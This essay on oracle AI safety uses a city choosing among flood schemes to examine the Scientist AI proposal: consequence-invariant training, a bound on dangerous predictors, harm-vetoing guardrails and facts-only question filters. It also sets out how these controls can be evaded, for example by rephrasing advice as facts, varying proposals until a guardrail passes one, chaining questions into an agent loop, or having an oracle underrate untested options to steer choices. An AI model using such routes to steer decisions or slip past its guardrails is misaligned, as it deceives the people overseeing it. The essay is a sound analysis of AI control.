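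However, a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Scheme 8 had a 0.8 chance if the forecast attracted private funders and a 0.2 chance if it didn't. If the funders stopped reading forecasts, an honest oracle that had been answering 0.8 would have to change its answer, because the answer could no longer attract them. The commenter who defended oracles explicitly set self-fulfilling prophecies aside.

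A narrower test can deal with this case. It leaves the funders as they were, so that 0.2 and 0.8 both remain correct, and changes something else that depends on which figure the oracle prints. For example, the oracle's developer might win a large contract if the city builds Scheme 8. If the oracle had been printing 0.2 and switches to 0.8 on learning of the contract, accuracy can't explain the switch, because both figures are correct. An oracle that always prints the lower of two correct figures would still print 0.2.

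### What training may not reward

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this kind of sensitivity from developing. Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what releasing its answers would cause. The ban covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. It applies to past, predicted and desired effects.

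This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes in the world. It also rules out the seemingly good practice of releasing several versions, comparing their forecasts with later events and keeping the most accurate, because a version that steered cities to Scheme 8 would win that comparison. For the same reason, clients who choose suppliers by their accuracy on past projects could reintroduce the forbidden signal, even if every developer followed the rule.

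The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own announcements, and developers can correct it when the evidence doesn't support such a forecast. They can't correct it on the grounds that an announcement would lead to a flood. If the city builds Scheme 1 and stays dry, developers may add that fact to the data for a later predictor as one more observation, but they can't feed it back into the current training run.

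The paper also gives a mathematical version of the condition. Take futures that the past evidence doesn't distinguish, and swap their labels in a way that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. If $\sigma$ is such a swap, a consequence-invariant predictor $Q$ satisfies

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x),$$

so it treats the swapped question exactly as it treated the original.

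In the earlier example of a marker that moves one step left or right, where any forecast between one quarter and three quarters comes true, left and right can trade places. Write $b(z)$ for the amount by which the forecast chance of a step to the right exceeds one half when the marker is at position $z$. The condition then requires

$$b(-z) = -b(z).$$

An answerer that always gives 0.75 has $b = 0.25$ everywhere, which breaks the condition. So does one that steers the marker towards position 10 from both sides. One that always pushes the marker back towards zero satisfies the condition, because zero is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition gives no protection in that case. They also say that the condition's strength depends on how many such swaps a problem allows, which they don't analyse. A flooded decade and a dry one aren't obvious mirror images,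 so it is hard to tell how much the condition would restrict an oracle's answers to the city.

The condition applies to the training process. We can't expect every half-trained predictor to satisfy it, because such a predictor will make lopsided errors of its own. The condition is also hard to check by looking at a system's answers.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards harmful effects might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. It assumes that a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor itself expects to raise the odds of a specified harm too far. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, releasing its answers raises those odds by more than a set amount compared with never answering. At every step of training,

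$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

All the predictors that training could start from can be sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the honest ones. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at most one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

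The proof is short. Within each band the dangerous share is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over the bands is also at most that. The strength of the bound therefore depends on how small $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot severely harm 100 initially healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

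$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper gives the figure only for a sense of scale. The true share could be very different, because a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of the predictors had that flaw, the dangerous share would be 1%.

They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training might still favour dangerous predictors by coincidence, if they shared some feature that it rewards. Nobody can calculate $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ directly. Researchers could search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small.

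Besides the two small numbers, the wider safety argument requires neutral starting assumptions and data, which nobody has chosen to steer the result. An ideal honest predictor must also be safe enough behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful. The design is for a predictor trained from scratch on records that distinguish established facts from things people have said, so it gives no guarantee for existing language models that make forecasts.

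Even with all of this in place, the bound would give the city little protection. It covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but two errors of 0.02 are enough to replace Scheme 1 with Scheme 3. It also doesn't cover accidental errors.

The guarantee doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor either. Bengio and colleagues say that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't, and they leave the safety of such systems, and of several interacting predictors, to future work. A city that follows the max rule forms such a system with its oracle. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the predictor is unlikely to have plans of its own, but the theorem gives no assurance about the city's scheme.

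### Objections to the proposal

The objections raymond d raised were to the 2025 version of Scientist AI, and the 2026 paper answers some of them better than others. One was that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, each with its own consistent set of answers, and a superintelligent system could choose among them undetected. In the newer design, the correct answer is an average over all the explanations, weighted by the evidence, so a predictor that relied on only one would be making an error that training corrects. But real training stops before it has corrected every error, so the predictor would still have some freedom to choose.

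Another objection is that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply what it learned to itself. Bengio and colleagues respond that training doesn't reward this, and that the predictor has to express its reasoning in statements people can inspect. They accept that a network might hold knowledge it never puts into words, and that a hidden optimiser could exist there. They think such an optimiser would have to either show up in the statements or make coordinated errors over a long period. This argument is reasonable for large conspiracies against human control, but much weaker for a decision that depends on a difference of two or three percentage points.

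*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle blind to every effect of its predictions would be ideal for safety, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and nobody yet knows how to train one. The oracle would have to ignore what a prediction reveals as well as what it causes. For example, it would have to avoid favouring a prediction because similar oracles would probably make it too. Consequence-invariant training is meant to provide a way to train such an oracle, but so far it is largely a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm for turning ordinary text into the records the predictor is supposed to learn from.

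*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a problem that better training wouldn't solve. If someone asked a Scientist AI how to cure cancer, the steps in its answer could include building an AI agent to do it. The answer might be honest, and the predictor might have no goal that depends on whether anyone followed it, but the reader would still have to notice the dangerous step. This is close to Wentworth's argument.

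How much protection the reader provides depends on how the reader chooses. A council that follows the max rule approves whichever plan ranks first, so its approval makes no difference to what the city builds. A council that would refuse to demolish every building on the flood plain, however good the forecast, applies values that the outcome measure omits. It may still approve a plan whose dangers it can't see, or one that it can't easily abandon later. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky admitted that he could not yet say precisely what human approval of a suggestion achieves.

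## What a facts-only rule still protects against

If the council's approval protects the city less than it appears to, the city could restrict what anyone may ask the oracle. A facts-only rule would allow factual questions but not requests for advice or plans. *Thinking inside the box* discussed which questions people might safely put to an oracle as early as 2012, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*.

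A facts-only rule is appealing because the true answer to a factual question doesn't depend on the oracle's preferences. Leaving aside forecasts that make themselves true, Scheme 1's chance of keeping the city dry is the same whatever the oracle would like the city to build. But "What should we build?" has a right answer only once somebody has decided what the city wants, and if the city hasn't said, the oracle has to decide for it. Advice also tends to come with reasons, which give a persuasive system more ways to influence the city's choice.

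In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a filter of this kind for a public version of their goal-free system. Users could ask questions only in a "fact mode" and couldn't ask how agents would behave. A second copy of the system would screen out forbidden questions and any others whose answers seemed likely to cause serious harm. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that the two constraints might be enough for a safe public interface, but they also expect access to need regulation.

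### Turning advice into facts

Suppose the city types "Which scheme should we build?" and the filter blocks the question. An official then lists the eight schemes, describes what the city wants as an event that will either happen or not, and asks how likely that event is under each scheme. The filter allows all eight questions because each has a true answer, and the city builds Scheme 1. An honest adviser with the same goal would have named the same scheme. Either way, the city gets up to three bits of selection from the answers.

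This translation works for any request that comes with a list of options and a goal whose achievement people can observe. A single factual question can replace the eight: "Which of these schemes has the best chance of avoiding major damage?" The true answer is "Scheme 1".

A city that can't agree on a goal can still get advice by asking for a fact about people. "Which of the eight schemes would a panel of engineers rate best?" has a true answer if the city names the engineers and the date on which they would meet. The engineers would consider cost and the villages downstream, so their verdict may well be a better guide than the table. The city could also check the answer by convening the panel, which is much faster than waiting for ten years of weather. But then nobody at city hall has stated what the scheme is supposed to achieve. If the city instead asks what the panel would propose, without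 listing any schemes, it hasn't supplied the menu either, and the factual answer it gets is a plan.

The Scientist AI's designers use much the same translation for another purpose. They want to train the predictor only on statements that are true or false, which excludes Bengio and colleagues' example, "Red is the best color". A statement that a particular person prefers red would be acceptable. In the same way, "Scheme 1 is best" can become "the engineers prefer Scheme 1", so nearly every value judgement has a factual counterpart that a filter would admit.

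A ban on asking how agents would behave blocks the question about the panel. Fornasiere and colleagues' example of a forbidden question is what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. It is less clear whether the ban also blocks the city's eight questions. Whether a wall keeps the city dry for ten years depends partly on whether the council pays for its upkeep, and councillors are agents. A ban on every question whose answer depends on human behaviour would rule out most questions about public policy. Yet their overview lists "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" among the questions the system should answer, which is the city's question with a different outcome.

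The other question can also be asked without mentioning the chemist. Someone could ask for the likely yield of each reaction on a list. If the second copy of the system blocked that question, it would be because of what the answer might lead to, not how the question was worded.

A facts-only rule therefore does not limit which of the listed schemes the city can reach, since factual questions can lead it to any scheme that honest advice could have. But the rule still has some value, because a city that can ask only factual questions must supply parts of the decision that it could otherwise have left to the oracle.

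### A label on training data

The Scientist AI papers also use the term "factual syntax", which is mainly a way of labelling what the predictor learns from, rather than a rule about questions. If the training data includes a web page claiming that the Earth is flat, the developers would record that a named source made this claim on a certain date. They reserve factual syntax, a plain statement with no speaker attached, for direct measurements, the results of computations, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate.

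The labels are meant to keep the predictor from learning to repeat what people often say. A thousand more pages saying the Earth is flat would teach it about the people who write such pages, but wouldn't necessarily change its estimate of the Earth's shape. So when a user asks a question in factual syntax, the answer should describe the world rather than predict what a person would reply.

This affects what an answer means but doesn't determine which answers are safe to give. "If the city demolished every building on the flood plain, it would avoid major flood damage" is phrased as a factual claim. Fact mode uses the label as a filter by requiring users to phrase their questions factually, but all eight of the city's questions are already phrased that way.

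### What the city still controls

Under a facts-only rule, someone at city hall has to write down "avoid major flood damage for ten years". A resident of a downstream village can read that sentence and object that it leaves the villages out. If the city had asked for advice instead, there might have been no such sentence to object to. Bengio and colleagues, who also leave it to people to specify a harm, warn that a specification that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. The city's sentence certainly couldn't withstand strong optimization, but it doesn't need to when the menu contains eight ordinary schemes.

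A menu written by engineers is also a safeguard, because it leaves out schemes like demolishing the flood plain. But a facts-only rule still lets the city ask a machine for the menu, since "Which flood schemes are technically possible here?" is a factual question.

The questions also leave a record. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to be stateless, so that each answer depends only on the current question. An auditor who puts the city's eight questions to the same version of such a predictor should get the same eight figures. The auditor can then add a ninth scheme or ask what each scheme would do to the villages. Nobody can rerun a conversation this way with a human consultant. A record can also reveal what somebody is trying to do. A single question about how a chemical reacts with oxygen could be homework, but a thousand questions about which reactions would remove the most oxygen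 from the atmosphere suggest that somebody wants to remove it.

Finally, the city can insist on figures without prose. This shuts out the stream of factual claims that persuaded people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but the protection comes from restricting the form of the answer, because "Why does Scheme 1 get 0.62?" is also a factual question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that users be able to ask for the justification of every argument. A city that worries about persuasion would therefore need a separate rule about what the oracle may print. It could give the explanations to its engineers and only the figures to the councillors.

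### Seven answers that nobody will check

People who answer factual questions usually have a reason to be careful, because events show who was right. Forecasting tournaments depend on resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding how a question turned out. The city could write excellent criteria for all eight of its questions, naming the river gauge, the amount of damage that counts as major and the closing date. But it would use only one set, because each of the other seven questions is about what would happen if the city built a scheme that it didn't build.

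Adding more cities only partly helps. If a hundred similar cities each ask about eight schemes and follow the max rule, the oracle makes 800 forecasts, but only a hundred can be checked against what happens. That would be enough to measure the chosen schemes' success rate to within about ten percentage points. But each of those hundred was the best forecast in its table, so the results give no direct evidence about the forecasts that lost.

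Mistakes that make a scheme look bad can therefore last indefinitely. Suppose the oracle gives floating barriers a 0.30 chance of working when the true chance is 0.75. No city builds one, so no dry decade ever shows that the forecast was too low, and every city with a good site for a barrier misses its best option. If the oracle had overrated barriers instead, cities would have built them and the floods would have revealed the mistake. This happens even when the oracle is honest, and an oracle that gains from steering the choice can underrate a scheme on purpose, knowing the forecast won't be tested.

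The city can test some of the assumptions behind the seven forecasts. All eight forecasts depend on how much rain falls and how high the river rises, and the weather doesn't depend on what the city builds. If the oracle also has to publish its forecasts of rainfall and river levels, the city can check them against what happens. The Scientist AI's Explainer component could help by proposing statements that bear on a question. The predictor gives each statement a probability, so an answer can come with a list of smaller claims, some of them about things people can observe. The city still can't test the final step, which is whether a wall that doesn't exist would have held.

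Even a forecast that gets tested may be about the wrong thing. The more firmly a question's criteria tie it to a particular record, the more the forecast is about that record instead of the outcome it is meant to measure. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) repeats a warning by Christiano and colleagues that a model may learn to predict only what cameras and other sensors will show, and somebody may have tampered with them. The city has a milder form of this problem when it defines "major flood damage" as insured losses above £10 million. A scheme that frightened insurers away from the river would do well on that definition without protecting any houses from flooding.

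### Tighter rules

To reduce the oracle's influence, a city can restrict its questions further or limit how it uses the answers. The table below compares five rules for the original eight schemes. Where a rule leaves several schemes open, the city picks one at random.

| Rule | Bits of selection, at most | Chance of staying dry | Easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, then the max rule | 3.00 | 62% | None needed |
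| No questions about the city's own actions | 0 | 47% | Ask about a similar city |
| Questions about only three schemes | 1.58 | 59% | Let other departments ask about the rest |
| Coin toss between the top two | 2.00 | 61% | Toss again |
| Reject schemes with forecasts below 0.35 | 0.42 | 54% | Raise the threshold |

Banning conditional questions about the asker's own actions removes the ranking and the fifteen percentage points it was worth. It can also make accurate answers impossible, as in the epidemic example. The ban is easy to evade, since the city can ask about an imaginary city with the same river and the same eight schemes. To prevent this, the filter would have to recognise every question whose answer bears on something the asker might do, which includes most questions worth asking.

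*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a milder restriction, under which the system answers as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the rest of the world, much like Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle. This reduces the oracle's discretion but doesn't change the selection, because Scheme 1 would still have a 0.62 chance in a world without the oracle.

Limiting the menu gives up surprisingly little of the benefit of asking. If the city draws three schemes at random, asks only about those and builds the best of them, its chance of staying dry averages 59%. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the bad schemes, and three candidates usually include at least one good one. Limiting the number of questions wouldn't have the same effect, because the answer to the single question "Which of the eight is best?" carries three bits. The limit also has to cover everyone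 who contributes to the decision, since three departments could ask about all eight schemes between them. Even a limit of one bit a year allows ten bits over ten years.

Tossing a coin between the top two schemes, a small version of what a quantilizer does, gives up only one percentage point. The difficulty is getting the council to accept the result. If it tosses in private and gets Scheme 2, it can keep tossing until it gets Scheme 1. A public draw would help, although councillors might then have to explain why they let a coin decide.

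The last rule uses the forecasts only to reject. A threshold of 0.35 removes Schemes 7 and 8 and leaves six, so the answers carry

$$\log_2 \frac{8}{6} = 0.42 \text{ bits}.$$

A random pick from the six survivors keeps the city dry 54% of the time, compared with 47% for a random pick from all eight. The city gets nearly half the benefit of a full ranking with about a seventh of the bits. In practice the city would do better, because its engineers wouldn't choose among the survivors at random.

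A veto also makes it harder for the oracle to steer the decision by misreporting its forecasts. Under the max rule, unnoticed errors of 0.02 let it choose among three schemes. With a veto threshold of 0.35, the same errors change nothing, because the nearest forecasts are 0.31 and 0.40. This protection depends on how close the forecasts are to the threshold, and a city with a different river might have three schemes with forecasts close to 0.35.

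The city has to fix the threshold before it reads the forecasts. At 0.50, four schemes survive and the veto conveys one bit of information. At 0.61, only Scheme 1 survives, so the veto selects the same scheme as the max rule.

### The guardrail in the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues give a detailed design for a guardrail that can veto their predictor's answers. Before the system releases an answer, its code queries the predictor for the probability of the specified harm with and without that answer.

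The design measures the increase in log-odds. A probability $p$ has log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, written $\operatorname{logit} p$. The system withholds the answer $q$ when

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold } q) \ge \alpha,$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, $H$ is the harm, $c$ is the context and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose.

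Suppose the harm is flooding in the downstream villages. The chance of this is 10% if the oracle stays silent. If it releases its forecast for Scheme 1, the city will probably build that scheme, and the chance rises to 18%. The log-odds go up by 0.68, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the answer and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. Doubling a very small risk from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds slightly more, by 0.69. The guardrail can therefore catch a small rise in the risk of a rare catastrophe that a limit in percentage points would miss.

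Unlike the predictor's training, the guardrail is designed to take the consequences of answers into account. In the city's case, it could keep the oracle's report on Scheme 1 from the council even if the oracle had no stake in the result.

The design assumes that silence is the safe option. This is reasonable when somebody asks about explosives, but the river will keep rising whether or not the oracle answers. Without a table, the city in the example chooses at random, which gives it a 47% chance of staying dry. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs separate analysis when withholding an answer carries its own risks.

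The same method could screen the actions of other AI systems. LawZero, which is developing the Scientist AI, intends it to block actions that may cause harm. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the organisation's immediate goal as a tool of this kind that would attach to existing commercial models. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* considers the full plan unworkable but welcomes the short-term part, which it interprets as training a language model to work out what might go wrong with a user's request.

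An experiment in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows how hard it can be to set the threshold. A simulated agent repeatedly chose among actions that could earn rewards or kill it, while a guardrail rejected the actions it estimated to be too dangerous. The researchers compared several guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One nearly eliminated deaths when the permitted chance of harm was small enough, but deaths were common when the limit was 0.1, since an agent that takes ten actions, each with a 10% chance of killing it, has a 65% chance of dying. A very cautious guardrail tended to overestimate the danger and rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little.

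### When vetoes add up to a choice

Withholding the forecast for Scheme 1 would protect the villages, but it would also give the city a different scheme. A council that builds the best of the schemes it has figures for would then build Scheme 2. If the guardrail withheld the first three forecasts, the council would build Scheme 4. Whoever can block up to $v$ answers can make any of the top $v+1$ schemes win, which amounts to

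$$\log_2(v+1)$$

bits of discretion. Two vetoes give 1.58 bits, and seven give all three.

An honest guardrail has no such freedom, since its harm forecasts determine what it blocks. But those forecasts are also about events that never happen. If the guardrail wrongly blocks Scheme 1, the city builds Scheme 2 and the villages stay dry, so the veto looks like a success even though the villages would have stayed dry under Scheme 1 too. The city could require the guardrail to publish the harm estimate behind each veto so that its engineers could at least challenge it, but publishing the estimate might reveal the answer the guardrail was withholding.

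An agent that may keep submitting proposals creates the reverse problem. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent. An agent that submits twenty different dangerous proposals has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A stateless predictor gives the same answer if the agent repeats a proposal, but the agent can vary the details.

Answers that pass individually may also be dangerous together. If each of the city's eight forecasts raised the log-odds of flooding the villages by 0.2, each would stay under a limit of 0.5. But if the effects added, the total increase would be 1.6, enough to raise a 10% risk to more than one third. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole series of answers, and they say designers must either check or assume that a system stays within it.

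One option they mention is a risk budget that the system divides among its answers. Say the city allows a total increase of 0.5 in log-odds over ten years and divides it equally among its 80 questions. Each answer may then raise the log-odds by only 0.00625. Starting from a 10% risk, that is about 0.06 of a percentage point, far too small for anyone to estimate reliably. The system could reserve most of the budget for the few answers that matter, but it would first need to know which ones those are.

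*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a loop of questions and actions could turn a goal-free predictor into an agent. This loop is the hardest case for rules like these. A facts-only filter would refuse "What should we do next?" but would allow "Given what happened last time, how likely is each of these steps to succeed?" The paper relies on other protections against this kind of misuse: guardrails built from the Scientist AI, security around access to the system, and the law.

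The city already consults its oracle in a slow loop. It asks, builds, watches the river for a year and asks again, and residents have time to object at every stage. A program could repeat this loop thousands of times a day. Each question would have a true answer and would pass a filter that checked questions one by one. Somebody would have to read the questions in order, along with the actions taken between them, to see that they made up a plan.
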